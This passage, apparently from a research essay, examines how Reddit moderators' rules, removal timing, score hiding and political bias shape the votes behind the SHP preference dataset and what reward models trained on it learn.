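Real moderators are less predictable than this. In *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025), Kim, Beniwal and colleagues tested how well programs could identify removed comments, using 100 comments from each of 97 subreddits that Chandrasekharan and colleagues had collected in 2016 and 2017. ChatGPT had an average F1 score of 0.70 when it was given only the subreddit's name, and 0.68 when it was also given the official rules. A much smaller model, trained separately on each subreddit's past removals, scored 0.81.

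Kim and colleagues give two reasons why the rules didn't help. Most violations involve incivility, hate speech or spam, which ChatGPT recognizes without instructions, and moderators' more specific criteria often can't be inferred from the published rules. There may be a third reason. Moderators made these decisions years before ChatGPT existed, so the rules may have changed by the time the researchers gave them to ChatGPT.

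The rules did help on some forums, though the average doesn't show this. On r/fantasyfootball, they raised ChatGPT's score from 0.32 to 0.48, while the model trained on removals reached 0.82. The table is therefore a better guide to which answers are at risk of removal than to what a particular moderator would do. A tired moderator might overlook the biscuit story on r/AskScience, and a strict one might decide that the single sentence adds too little to r/ChangeMyView.

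### Forums on the same subject

Some of the variation between forums comes from their subjects, since questions about history and cooking need different kinds of answers. Comparing forums that share a subject is a fairer test of whether communities develop separate standards.

Hessel, Tan and Lee (2016), in *Science, AskScience, and BadScience*, studied how such forums coexist. In Reddit's first eight years of posts and comments, they found pairs of subreddits in which one name was the other with something added, as in r/science and r/AskScience. They kept the pairs with similar content, then dropped those whose added word appeared fewer than three times, which left 572 pairs. They sorted the added words by meaning, placing "ask", "help" and "learn" in a group for learning and self-improvement, which covers r/AskScience, and "bad", "shitty" and "funny" in a group for parody, which covers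 r/BadScience.

The team then asked whether a new forum draws people away from the old one. They matched each of 5,516 r/science users who had just posted or commented on r/AskScience for the first time with a user who had been about equally active on r/science but had never tried r/AskScience. Over the next 30 days, those who had tried r/AskScience were more likely to increase their activity on r/science. The difference was smaller among the most active users.

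Hessel and colleagues don't claim that trying the second forum caused the increase, because a growing interest in science could explain both. Still, the result suggests that the two forums serve different needs and many people use both. If so, the same person may write a casual comment in one and a careful explanation in the other.

This is only indirect evidence that the forums' standards differ, because Hessel and colleagues compared names, content and activity, and left differences in how the forums discuss their shared subject to later research.

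Park and colleagues compared predicted votes for r/AskScience, its parody r/ShittyAskScience, and r/AskScienceDiscussion. Approval followed similar patterns in all three, but the parody was more tolerant of toxic, casual and rude comments. r/AskScience favored humor much more strongly than the other two did, despite its strict moderation. Park and colleagues suggest that a comment that is funny and also follows the rules is usually a good one. Removals probably contribute too, because if moderators take down comments that are only jokes, the funny comments left for readers to vote on are mostly real answers with a joke in them. A reward model trained on those votes, with the removed jokes missing from its data, could learn that humor improves a scientific answer.

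### AI-written answers

Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, forums have also had to decide whether answers must be written by a person. The examples in *AI Rules?* (2024), a study of forum policies on AI, include a ban on messages written by ChatGPT, a rule limiting posts about AI to weekends, and a rule allowing AI-enhanced images under certain conditions.

Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman (2023), in *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, searched the rules of 87,596 English-language subreddits in the summer of 2023. About 4% had a rule on AI, but among the largest 1% of subreddits, 20% did. They also interviewed fifteen moderators of communities that restricted AI-written content, including two each from r/AskHistorians, r/ExplainLikeImFive and r/ChangeMyView.

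The moderators of r/AskHistorians worried mainly about accuracy. One complained that AI-written answers include fake citations, which make them look well researched. In a forum that expects sources, fake citations are worse than none because readers may trust the answer more. But one moderator was willing to accept an answer that an expert on German history wrote in German and translated with ChatGPT, since the ideas would still be the expert's own.

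The moderators of r/ExplainLikeImFive also objected to inaccuracy, but one said that even a correct AI answer would miss the point of the forum, which is for people to write explanations in their own words. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView were less worried. They cared most about human connection, and one would accept a post polished by ChatGPT if enough of the wording was the poster's own.

r/ChangeMyView later became the site of a dispute over undisclosed AI comments. In April 2025 its moderators revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had posted AI-generated comments there to study whether AI could change people's views, as described in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The moderators had not authorized the experiment. According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated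 comments*, they said it broke several of the forum's rules, including a ban on bots and a requirement to disclose the use of AI to generate comments.

Rules against AI-generated answers hardly affect SHP, which includes only posts made before 2023, but they matter more for newer collections. Most rules about answers concern something visible in the text, such as a joke or a missing source, but these depend on who or what wrote it. r/ExplainLikeImFive could treat two identical explanations of why the sky is blue differently because a person wrote one and a program wrote the other. A reward model given only the text can't learn this distinction. Moderators often have trouble making it too, and the ones Lloyd and colleagues interviewed relied on clues such as a sudden change in a user's style.

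### Whether SHP's answers are "rooted in some objectivity"

The Stanford team chose subreddits by four criteria. Each subreddit needed at least 100,000 subscribers, posts that usually contained a question or instruction, and readers who valued answers for their helpfulness. Its comments also had to be "rooted in some objectivity" and not entirely about personal experience. The team gave r/AskScience as an example of a forum that qualifies and r/AskAmericans as one that doesn't.

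The rules of r/AskHistorians and r/AskScience easily satisfy this criterion. The subject matter of r/LegalAdvice and r/AskDocs does too, since statutes and symptoms exist regardless of a commenter's opinion. r/AskCulinary is less formal, but readers can test most of its answers in a kitchen.

r/ChangeMyView is a harder case. Its comment rules require a challenge but no evidence, and its posts cover vaccination, where there are facts to appeal to, as well as abortion and marriage, where many disputes are about values. It also strains the criterion that posts should contain a question or instruction, because its users post opinions. The added words "Change my view that" make each opinion read like an instruction, and the most helpful answer is then presumably the most persuasive one.

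Readers of r/AskScienceFiction can check an answer against the book or film, so answers there are objective in a limited sense. But a correct explanation of how a lightsaber cuts through a door is still about something that doesn't exist. A reward model trained on preference pairs from this subreddit learns to favor explanations that fit a story, and it won't always be clear from the question that it is about fiction.

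r/ChangeMyView and r/AskScienceFiction together supply 19% of SHP's pairs, while r/AskHistorians and r/AskScience supply 5%. The criterion kept out forums devoted to personal experience, but it let in a large amount of argument and fiction.

The team also applied the criterion to whole subreddits, not single answers. In the raspberry example, the commenter who wrote the other answer in the pair says raspberry juice stains fade within weeks and hopes someone takes plenty of photos of her dress before then. This may well be true, but it doesn't help anyone separate the seeds. SHP accepts only comments with a score of at least 2, so even this answer had more upvotes than downvotes.

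## How and when moderators remove comments

A rule affects the votes only if someone enforces it, and the effect depends on when the comment is removed. If a moderator removes an answer after three hours, many readers may already have voted on it or compared other answers with it, but if a program removes it on arrival, no reader sees it. *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions* (Schluger, Chang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes reactive moderation, in which moderators act on comments that are already public, from pre-screening, in which a comment needs approval before it appears. Reddit relies mainly on reactive moderation, but its moderators also use programs that stop some comments before anyone can vote on them.

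### From posting to removal

If someone posts the skating anecdote on r/AskScience, AutoModerator checks it first. The program looks for words, phrases or patterns that the moderators have listed, which might include "when I was a kid". The moderators also choose whether it removes a matching comment, holds it for review, or leaves it up and reports it. AutoModerator's removals take effect immediately (Guo and Caine, 2025, *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit*), so nobody can vote on those comments. Nobody can vote on a held comment either, unless a moderator approves it.

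Late approval causes a problem for SHP's timing rule. If a moderator approves the anecdote at noon, Reddit still lists it as posted at 9:00. Suppose another user explained the structure of ice at 10:00 and ended up with a higher score. SHP would keep this pair on the assumption that the explanation overcame a one-hour disadvantage, but readers could see the explanation two hours before the anecdote. SHP doesn't record which comments moderators held, so its users can't exclude such pairs.

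In 2026 Reddit began testing a more flexible filter called Rules Hub. According to Android Authority, it uses language models to judge whether a post or comment goes against the intent of a rule, and moderators decide whether it flags suspected violations or removes them automatically. A language model can recognize an anecdote that contains none of the listed phrases. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Reddit expands test of moderation tools* that more than 700 communities had tried Rules Hub by August, when Reddit widened the test. If many forums choose automatic removal, voters will see fewer rule-breaking answers than they did when SHP's threads were active.

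If no program stops the anecdote, it appears in the thread and readers can vote on it. A reader who thinks it breaks a rule can report it, which adds it to the moderators' queue of comments and posts awaiting a decision. The comment normally stays visible while it waits, so it keeps collecting votes. No number of downvotes will remove it. Guo and Caine note that votes affect a comment's prominence, but only moderators and their programs can remove it for breaking a subreddit's rules.

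A moderator may find the anecdote in the queue or come across it in the thread. Removal is the most common penalty. *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024) found that comment removals made up about four out of five enforcement actions in public logs of moderators' actions from 2018. The share was stable over time, but communities choose whether to publish these logs, and those that do may not be typical.

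After moderators remove a comment, readers can no longer see its text or vote on it, but the votes they gave other answers while it was visible remain. For example, a reader might upvote an explanation of ice because it is much better than an anecdote in the same thread. If moderators then remove the anecdote, the upvote remains, though later readers can't make the same comparison.

A commenter can ask the moderators to reconsider a removal. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) reports that on r/ChangeMyView, a moderator usually replies to the removed comment with the reason and instructions for an appeal. A third removal there within six months leads to a temporary ban. Moderators can still read a removed comment unless its author deletes it, so they can judge the appeal on the original text. If the appeal succeeds, the comment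 can collect votes again, but readers who visited while it was removed could not see it.

Reddit's staff can also remove a comment from any subreddit if it breaks sitewide rules. Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (H1 2024)*, a filing with the state of California, says the company expects volunteer moderators to remove such content and report it. Users who break these rules may receive a warning, then suspensions of three and seven days, then a permanent ban.

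A comment may collect votes before Reddit's staff act on it, depending on how they find it. Reddit's automated systems intercept about 25,000 posts and comments a day and act almost instantly against hate and violence, according to 24matins' *Reddit dégaine sa propre IA pour freiner le spam et les faux comptes* (2026). Copyright complaints take longer because a rightsholder has to find the material first. Reddit took down 258,855 items after such complaints in the first half of 2026 and restored 599 after valid objections, according to Van der Sar's *Reddit's Copyright Removals Rise as Repeat Infringer Bans Drop*. The removed items probably include few answers to questions about bread or physics.

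Reddit also cancels votes that it considers inauthentic, nearly 2 million a day according to 24matins. A comment's score can therefore fall without any reader changing their mind.

### How much moderators remove

Reddit's transparency reports give removal totals for the whole site. In 2020, moderators and their bots removed 4% of all content and Reddit's staff removed another 2%, according to The Markup's *The Shadows of Removed Posts Are Hiding in Plain Sight on Reddit*. In the second half of 2025, users shared over 2.2 billion posts and comments, and moderators and staff removed more than 150 million of them, or about 7%. These totals combine posts with comments and include spam, so they are a poor measure of how many answers to questions are removed.

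In *Multilingual Content Moderation*, Ye, Sikka and colleagues (2023) recorded 1.8 million comments from 56 subreddits over three weeks and later checked which ones moderators had removed. The removal rate was 1.84% overall, but it ranged from zero in one subreddit to 21.74% in another. The researchers attribute this range to differences in topics, rules and enforcement.

Most of the removed comments, which are missing from the data, were not abusive. People who read a sample of them judged 72% to be inoffensive. One recommended an Instagram account for help with Minecraft, which the researchers took to be self-promotion. Another, from the subreddit for the game Halo, only expressed disappointment with a Halo-themed console.

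Srinivasan and colleagues counted 22,788 removals (0.5%) among 4,176,818 comments posted on r/ChangeMyView between January 2013 and March 2018. The true rate was somewhat higher, because they counted removals only from 2015 onward. About 12% of discussions lost at least one comment. The count covers replies at every level of a discussion, so it doesn't show how many top-level comments moderators removed for failing to challenge the poster.

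Moderators of r/science remove far more. In the summer of 2016, they took down about 52% of comments by first-time commenters, according to *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* (Matias, 2016). In one discussion, they removed 1,497 of 2,186 comments, or 68%.

Reliable removal rates for r/AskHistorians and r/AskScience are hard to find, although removals probably matter more there than in the other forums in SHP. Both had at least 5,000 removals in the ten months of data that Chandrasekharan and colleagues collected, but calculating a rate also requires the total number of comments. r/AskScience shares some of r/science's rules, so its rate may be closer to r/science's than to r/ChangeMyView's, but this is a guess, and rates vary too widely across forums to justify a precise estimate.

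### How long removal takes

On r/ChangeMyView, about 40% of removals came more than two hours after the comment was posted. Two hours is a long time in a popular thread, because early comments have the best chance of reaching the top. A joke that stays up that long can attract votes and push serious answers down the page, and removing it doesn't bring back readers who left before reaching those answers.

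Some removals take much longer. When Ye, Sikka and colleagues checked comments again after two months, they found that 93% of the removals had happened within seven days. Chandrasekharan and colleagues' 24-hour check therefore missed some removals. This is less of a problem for old threads in SHP, because moderators had months or years to act before Stanford's team collected the comments.

But a long wait before collection doesn't undo the effects of a slow removal. Suppose moderators took down the skating anecdote after six hours in one thread and after six seconds in another. Both threads would look the same in SHP, because neither contains the anecdote. In the first thread, though, readers would have had six hours to vote on the other answers while the anecdote was competing with them.

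### Answers that nobody writes

Rules can also keep an answer out of the data by discouraging someone from writing it. A cook who knows that r/AskHistorians removes family stories may not bother to describe the ship's biscuit her grandmother made. Unlike a removed answer, an unwritten one leaves no trace in the thread. Rules could also encourage answers, if careful writers contribute more when they expect moderators to remove jokes.

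J. Nathan Matias tested the effect of displaying the rules on r/science. For 29 days in August and September 2016, software placed a notice at the top of randomly chosen discussions of journal articles. According to Pacific Standard's *A Simple Way to Reduce Harassment in Online Discussion Groups*, the notice warned that the forum's 1,200 moderators would remove jokes, memes, abuse, off-topic comments and medical advice. The moderators changed the forum's code so that they couldn't tell which discussions had the notice and it couldn't influence their removal decisions.

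The experiment covered 2,190 discussions and 18,264 comments by newcomers. Without the notice, a newcomer's comment had a 52.5% chance of following the rules, judged by whether moderators left it up. The notice raised that chance by about 8 percentage points and increased the number of newcomer comments by 70% on average. The table applies these averages to a group of discussions that would have attracted 1,000 newcomer comments without the notice.

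| | Without the notice | With the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer comments | 1,000 | 1,700 |
| Left up | 525 | about 1,035 |
| Removed | 475 | about 665 |

The calculation suggests that the notice nearly doubled the number of acceptable comments without reducing the number of unacceptable ones. This estimate is rough, because discussions differed greatly in size, and Matias says only that the number of removals may have increased. The notice may therefore have added to moderators' work.

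Matias couldn't tell whether the notice changed how people wrote or which people chose to write, because the software recorded only those who commented. The experiment also doesn't show how many answers the rules themselves deter, because r/science had the same rules and moderators in both groups of discussions and only the notice differed. Regular members who had learned not to post anecdotes would have behaved the same way with or without it.

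People can also learn from having their own contributions removed. Alsup (2026), in *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds*, describes research by Liangfei Qiu of the University of Florida and Guohou Shan of Northeastern University. They studied more than 99,000 posts by about 10,000 users in 40 subreddits. Users whose posts were removed tended to break fewer rules afterwards, and their later posts received more upvotes. Both associations were stronger when moderators explained the removal. Users also seemed to learn from seeing others' posts removed.

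This research concerns posts, not the comments that SHP compares, and the improvement may have other causes. People sometimes write their worst comment when angry, then calm down whether or not a moderator intervenes. Srinivasan and colleagues used the delay before removal to separate the two explanations on r/ChangeMyView. Some users commented again after breaking a rule but before a moderator removed the offending comment, so the removal couldn't have influenced those later comments.

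The team compared each user's last comment before the removal with their first one after it. To account for tempers cooling over time, they matched each user with another whose offending comment stayed up slightly longer. If one user's comment was removed after two hours and the other's after two and a half, the second user's behavior around the two-hour mark shows what happens without a removal. The team made 1,139 such matches for comments in the same discussion as the removal and 775 for comments in other discussions.

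The removal made the next comment less likely to break a rule, but the team found no evidence that it reduced swearing or raised scores. A simpler before-and-after comparison had shown improvements in both, so some of the extra upvotes in Qiu and Shan's study may also have come from users returning to their usual behavior after a bad moment. Srinivasan and colleagues found that people were somewhat more likely to leave r/ChangeMyView after a removed comment than after other comments.

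The effect may also depend on who removes the comment. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) studied 11.8 million moderation events from 2021 to 2025, each with a public message telling the user about a removal. They counted users as self-censoring if their posting dropped unusually sharply, and as complying if they neither self-censored nor had an unusually high rate of later removals. Users complied most and self-censored least after messages from bots. They self-censored most after messages from accounts shared by a team of moderators.

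This doesn't prove that people take criticism better from a program, because bots may handle simpler violations, such as a badly formatted title, which a user can easily correct. The researchers also identified bots by looking for "bot" or "auto" in the username, which misses some bots. But if moderation drives people away, a forum loses their future answers as well as the one that broke a rule, and a preference dataset can't show what those answers would have contained.

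### What moderators miss

Many comments that break widely shared norms stay up. Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, estimated how many such comments there were in 97 of Reddit's most popular subreddits. They used the eight norms that Chandrasekharan and colleagues had found across most of the site, such as bans on personal attacks and bigotry. They first ran classifiers that caught almost every violation but also flagged many innocent comments. Paid workers then read a sample of the flagged comments and decided which were real violations.

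By this measure, about 6% of comments violated at least one of the norms in 2016 and 2017, and about 4% did in December 2020. The margins of error overlap, so the apparent decline may be due to chance. Moderators had removed only about 5% of the violations in the earlier period and 11% in the later one. They were most likely to remove pornography and bigotry, and least likely to remove inflammatory political claims and vulgar or misogynistic language.

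In the later period, moderators therefore removed about half a percent of all comments for these violations. The figures from Ye, Sikka and colleagues are similar. They found that moderators removed 1.84% of comments and that a little over a quarter of those were offensive. The two teams studied different forums and used different definitions, so the agreement may be partly luck.

Moderators may have seen some of the rest and left them up, either because the subreddit permits vulgar language or because they decided to tolerate a rude remark. The estimate also leaves out comments that break only a subreddit's own rules, such as a polite anecdote on r/AskScience. Moderators who care most about the quality of answers may catch a much larger share of those, so the 11% figure isn't a reliable way to estimate how many anecdotes survive there.

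A reward model can learn that readers dislike an insult if moderators leave it up and readers downvote it. If readers enjoy the insult and upvote it, the model learns that they like it, and the forum's rule against insults doesn't correct this.

### Hidden scores and the order of comments

Moderators also influence votes on the comments they leave up. They can hide the scores of new comments for up to 24 hours, so that early readers judge a comment without seeing how others voted. They can also change the default order of comments, for example by putting the newest at the top. A setting called contest mode hides the scores and shuffles the comments.

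The case for hiding scores rests on evidence that people follow earlier voters. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) describes an experiment on more than 100,000 comments on a news discussion site. The researchers gave some new comments one artificial upvote, gave others one artificial downvote, and left the rest alone. The extra upvote made the next reader 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final score by 25% on average. The extra downvote had no lasting effect on scores, because other readers tended to correct it.

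That site didn't rank comments by popularity, so the artificial upvote worked by changing the number that readers saw. On Reddit, an upvote can also move a comment up the page, which should make the effect larger. Yet comments in the earlier Reddit experiment showed the reverse pattern, and only the downvote had an effect. Hidden scores may explain part of the difference, since readers can't respond to them. The two sites also had different users and displayed comments differently.

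If Reddit hides comment scores but still sorts by them, a reader can guess that the first comment is popular. Only a setting such as contest mode hides both the scores and the ranking, and it makes a long thread harder to read.

SHP doesn't record which of these settings a subreddit used. A score of 60 may reflect 60 fairly independent judgments in a subreddit that hid scores, or a few early votes and many later ones that followed them in a subreddit that showed scores. When a dataset includes pairs from both, the reward model treats their labels as equally reliable.

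### What the record keeps

Threads mark some moderator removals with a "[removed]" label, but *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) notes that the label also covers removals by Reddit's staff. A "[deleted]" label is not evidence that a comment broke a rule, since its author may have deleted it only out of embarrassment over downvotes or concern about privacy.

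When moderators remove content, it is hidden but not necessarily erased. The Markup found that images in removed posts were still available to anyone who had the direct address or looked through the comment history of the moderator who removed the post. The images did disappear if the author deleted the post. Moderators can still read a removed comment after the public loses access to it. Srinivasan and colleagues obtained the removed comments they studied by asking the moderators of r/ChangeMyView.

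Without that kind of help, a researcher needs a copy from before the removal. For years the main source was Pushshift, an archive that copied posts and comments as they appeared. A scrape, in contrast, collects whatever is on the page at a later date. The two methods preserve different parts of the record:

| What happened to the comment | Copy made at posting | Scrape made months later |
|---|---|---|
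| AutoModerator removed it at once | Nothing | No text |
| A moderator removed it after three hours | Text, but hardly any votes | No text |
| Its author deleted it the next day | Text, but hardly any votes | No text |
| It stayed up | Text, but hardly any votes | Text and final score |

Neither the early copy nor the later scrape alone shows how readers judged an answer before its removal. The early copy captures the text before readers have voted, and the later scrape is too late to capture either the text or the votes. To get both, a developer would need to request the comment repeatedly during its first hours.

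Guo and Caine explain that Pushshift also never captured comments that moderation bots removed immediately. A forum that relies heavily on AutoModerator would therefore look more lenient in the archive than it was, because its most predictable violations are missing. The archive did include comments that human moderators removed later, but according to Guo and Caine, researchers who request these comments get "[removed]" instead of the original text. To preserve that text, an archive has to keep the first copy it made of each comment.

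To avoid both problems, Guo and Caine used public moderation logs, which include the text of removed comments. In October 2019, 340 subreddits were voluntarily publishing such logs, and the researchers collected 36,514 entries. Most of these subreddits were tiny, and half averaged about two users online at a time, so their logs are a poor guide to moderation in a subreddit with millions of subscribers.

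*The Big Ban Theory* (2026), a dataset about the effects of moderation, leaves out removed posts because they were inaccessible. It uses comments from the affected subreddits in the three months before and after a peak in removals in June 2022. Such data can show how a community reacted to the removals, but not what the removed posts contained.

Reddit data has become harder to access since Stanford's team built SHP. Qiu and Shan collected their data through Pushshift before Reddit restricted its use. In October 2025, Reddit sued the AI company Perplexity and three other organizations, accusing them of scraping its users' comments on an industrial scale, according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS News Hour. In August 2026, Hutchinson reported that Reddit was limiting what people could see without logging in.

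Copies of the data still circulate. Zhou and colleagues used a downloadable archive shared by volunteers, with records up to December 2025. Moderators' public messages in that archive show whose comments were removed and often why. This was enough to study how users behaved afterwards, but it wouldn't be enough to train a reward model.

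## Do moderators and voters agree?

Suppose a moderator of r/AskScience removes the skating anecdote before anyone votes on it. If readers would have downvoted it, the data lose an easy comparison between a weak answer and a good one. The loss is more serious if readers would have upvoted it above the explanation of why ice floats. The explanation then looks like the readers' favorite because the moderator removed the answer they preferred, and the data reflect the moderator's standard instead of the voters'.

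Researchers can't observe how readers would have voted on removed comments if they had stayed up, so the evidence on which case is more common is indirect. It comes mostly from interviews, surveys and the scores of comments that moderators reviewed but left up.

### A popular question on r/AskHistorians

Gilbert studied r/AskHistorians from April 2017 to March 2018, interviewing 18 people from the forum and exchanging private messages with four more. Twelve of the 22 were current or former moderators, six had expert flair, and four had no formal role. The moderators also gave Gilbert the complete log of one thread, including the comments they had removed.

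In that thread, a user posted photographs of women performing a sex show for men in uniform and asked about their context and whether such shows were common. The question received 15,023 upvotes, making it the fifth most popular in the forum's history. The moderators considered removing it because they thought the photographs humiliated the women a second time, but they left it up.

Readers left 723 comments, of which 39 remained. Only two of those were top-level comments, both written by moderators. One explained the forum's rules. In the other, a moderator answered the question, guessing that the men were American soldiers in Korea and describing research on similar entertainment in wartime Japan. With only one answer left, the thread couldn't supply a pair of answers to compare, however many people voted.

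Few of the removed comments seriously tried to answer the question. When the thread had 594 comments, a moderator counted 534 that only asked where the other comments had gone or complained about the removals. Most of the remaining 60 were one-liners, and a few were longer but speculative. The log also includes jokes about the women's bodies and insults to the moderators.

Reddit made this worse by including removed comments in the count at the top of a thread. Newcomers expected hundreds of comments, found almost none, and posted to ask why. Moderators removed those questions too, which widened the gap between the count and the visible comments and confused the next readers. Moderators can therefore remove most of a forum's comments without disagreeing much with voters about which answers are good.

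Some readers disagreed with the moderators. Many had come from r/all, a page that collects popular posts from across Reddit. One of them wrote that speculation or anecdotes would be better than hundreds of removals. Another user, replying to Gilbert's request for participants, wanted to see every answer and let the votes decide.

The moderators told Gilbert that most voters don't know enough history to judge an answer, that votes reflect voters' biases, and that early answers win votes whatever their quality. One flaired user, Dennis McClendon, described finding questions three or four hours late. By then, someone who had once read a chapter on the subject in college had posted what McClendon considered a C-minus answer and collected 30 or 40 upvotes. Only eight or ten people would see McClendon's own answer. This shows that voters will approve a weak answer, but most never saw the better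 one, so it doesn't show that they prefer the weak one.

Gilbert (2023), in *Towards Intersectional Moderation*, recounts, as legend, how the forum became strict. Its founder, a libertarian, preferred to leave users alone, and this worked while the forum was small. As it grew, members saw others upvote Holocaust denial, denial of the genocide of American Indians, and the Lost Cause, a myth that plays down slavery's part in the American Civil War. If the story is accurate, the moderators were overruling voters on matters of fact. Gilbert gives no vote counts, so the story doesn't show how often such myths outscored accurate answers.

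In the earlier study, a moderator who specializes in the Holocaust explained to Gilbert why moderators and voters might disagree. A denier can make a false claim about crematoria in one sentence, but anyone replying has to explain how crematoria work, which few people are prepared to do. Readers also tend to believe what fits their view of the world.

Regular members mostly approve of the moderation. In the moderators' 2016 census, which received 3,893 responses, 91.6% of respondents judged the moderators' efforts "just about right." But people who dislike strict moderation are less likely to stay long enough to answer a census, and Gilbert acknowledges that the interviewees also generally liked the forum.

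Strict moderation didn't usually leave popular questions unanswered. One moderator checked the top 50 posts of each month over two years and found that 96% had a response. But a preference pair needs two responses, and this figure doesn't show how many threads had a second.

### Users and moderators on r/ChangeMyView

Researchers need moderators' private records to measure agreement directly, but moderators are reluctant to share them. For *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*, Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023) approached the moderators of 20 large subreddits, and only those of r/ChangeMyView agreed to all of the study's procedures. The team collected 441,000 comments over about three months in 2021, along with users' reports and moderators' decisions.

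The following spring, 798 users of the forum took a survey. Each saw five comments that someone had reported for breaking a rule. For each comment, they said what they would do as a moderator and what they thought the real moderators would do. The researchers waited until after these questions to show them the forum's rules and ask how much they supported each one.

Users liked the rules, with average support ranging from 3.5 out of 5 for the ban on accusing others of bad faith to 4.5 for the rule on deltas and the rule that direct replies must challenge the poster. But they often disagreed with how moderators applied them. The estimated correlation between users' wish to remove a comment and the moderators' decision ranged from 0.15 for the rule on challenging the poster to 0.45 for the rule on deltas, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

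The rule with the lowest agreement also matters most for SHP, since it applies only to top-level comments. Users predicted that moderators would remove 39% of the comments reported under this rule, but moderators had removed 80%. Users generally wanted slightly fewer removals than they predicted. Moderators therefore seem to have removed many top-level comments that ordinary users would have left up.

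Part of the gap may come from users not having the rules in mind. When users saw the rules and judged the same comments again, they found more violations, at a rate closer to the moderators' removal rate. But their judgments about which comments broke the rules did not clearly correlate better with the moderators' decisions.

Moderators weren't very consistent. In a pilot survey, four of the forum's 19 moderators judged 134 old comments, with two moderators per comment. The two disagreed 14% of the time, compared with 28% for pairs of users judging the same comments. Yet the surveyed moderators disagreed with the original decision 26% of the time, almost as often as users did (30%). Some of the apparent conflict between moderators and users may therefore come from decisions that another moderator, or the same one on another day, would have made differently. The pilot was small, and the researchers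 chose its comments to include unusual cases.

Two features of the survey limit what it implies about votes. It covers reported comments, which are more contentious than most because the commenter thought them acceptable and at least one reader didn't. Agreement across all comments would be higher, since most give nobody a reason to want them removed. Wanting a comment removed is also different from downvoting it. A user might downvote a weak argument but not want it removed, or upvote a joke while accepting that the rules exclude it.

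Srinivasan and colleagues found that removals on this forum reduced rule-breaking but did not clearly raise scores or change a user's chance of winning a delta from the original poster. These results are weaker evidence, but they would make sense if the rules and the votes reward different things.

But the comparison relies on single comments, whose scores depend heavily on the thread. In discussions other than the one with the removal, the matched users' scores already differed before the removal, so the comparison is least reliable for the outcome that matters here.

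### Comments that moderators approve

Moderators also approve some of the comments they review, and approved comments, unlike removed ones, keep collecting votes. *On Positive Moderation Decisions* (Samory, 2021) uses more than two years of public moderation logs to compare approved comments from 49 subreddits with removed comments and with comments that no moderator had reviewed.

Approved comments were closer to removed comments than to unreviewed ones in anger, swearing and toxicity, as measured by a program that estimates how likely a comment is to drive people out of a discussion. The approved comments included sarcasm, accusations, arguments about race and gender, and complaints about the moderators. They also had the highest scores of the three groups, after Samory adjusted for the typical scores in each subreddit. In these cases, moderators and voters both accepted provocative comments.

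The high scores may have other causes. A popular comment has more readers, so someone is more likely to report it and a moderator is more likely to review it. But removed comments stop gaining votes, which holds their scores down. The subreddits had also volunteered to publish their logs through a project that opposes censorship, so their moderators are probably more tolerant than those of r/AskHistorians.

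Samory's results also show a risk in using a program to reconstruct moderators' decisions. Researchers usually train such programs to distinguish removed comments from comments still on the site, most of which no moderator has reviewed. Programs that Samory trained this way had a median accuracy of 74% on that task. But when tested on comments that moderators had reviewed and approved, they classified only 46% as acceptable. They tended to reject swearing and accusations that moderators had tolerated. A developer who cleaned a vote dataset with a program like this could discard comments that both the moderators and the voters had accepted.

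### Political bias

Political disagreement could make moderators' decisions differ systematically from voters'. Godfrey (2024) interviewed Justin Huang of the University of Michigan for *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*. Huang, Jangwon Choi and Yuqin Wan studied removals in more than a hundred subreddits and found that moderators were more likely to remove comments whose politics opposed their own. Huang said the bias wasn't limited to one side.

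According to Dataconomy (2024), the team examined more than 600 million comments. On a scale from 0 for a staunch Republican to 100 for a staunch Democrat, users averaged 58 and moderators 62. Because these averages are so close, biased moderators may often remove comments that most voters in the same subreddit would have downvoted for the same political reason. Moderators and members could still be far apart in some subreddits, and there a biased removal would go against the voters' preferences.

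Votes are unlikely to correct the bias where moderators and voters lean the same way. Gilbert's r/AskHistorians study cites Mills's research on two subreddits for supporters of political candidates, where users upvoted whatever confirmed the majority's views. If moderators remove some of the dissent and voters downvote the rest, the highest-scoring answers will look more widely accepted than they are.

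The extent of the bias may depend on who volunteers to moderate. In an experiment described in Nautilus, researchers measured people's willingness to censor political comments and their "identity fusion," a feeling of being one with a group or cause. Strongly fused participants censored almost 30% of the comments that conflicted with their politics and about 16% of those they agreed with. Weakly fused participants censored about 20% of each.

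Moderators have little opportunity for this kind of bias in most of SHP's subreddits, because few answers about baking or physics reveal the author's politics. r/ChangeMyView is the obvious exception. Srinivasan and colleagues report that its moderators don't remove comments for their topic or content as long as they follow the rules. That policy should help, but a moderator's sympathies can still affect whether they judge a comment to be hostile or to add anything meaningful.

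### Where members welcome strict enforcement

Some communities object to removals more than others. In *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance*, Weld, Leibmann and colleagues (2024) collected 1.89 million posts and comments from January 2020 to June 2021 in which people discussed the moderators of their own subreddit. Like Leibmann and colleagues, they used a language model to classify these, and it labeled about 40% negative and 9% positive.

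The team then compared communities by the share of their content that moderators removed, adjusting for differences such as size. The table shows the share of comments about moderators that were negative.

| Content removed | News communities | Other communities |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or less | 48% | 26% |
| 2% to 3% | 39% | 33% |

In news communities, stricter enforcement was associated with fewer complaints about moderators. In other communities, more removals were associated with more complaints. The data don't show why news communities differ, but perhaps their members want someone to take down false or inflammatory material. In the other communities, the removals may not have caused the complaints, since a quarrelsome community gives its moderators more to remove and is also more likely to complain about them.

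Complaints are an imperfect guide to what voters want, because someone whose comment was just removed has more reason to write about the moderators than a satisfied reader does. The language model's labels also matched human labels only 72% of the time. The researchers didn't treat question forums as a separate category, so the table doesn't show whether readers of r/AskScience or r/AskCulinary want more or fewer removals.

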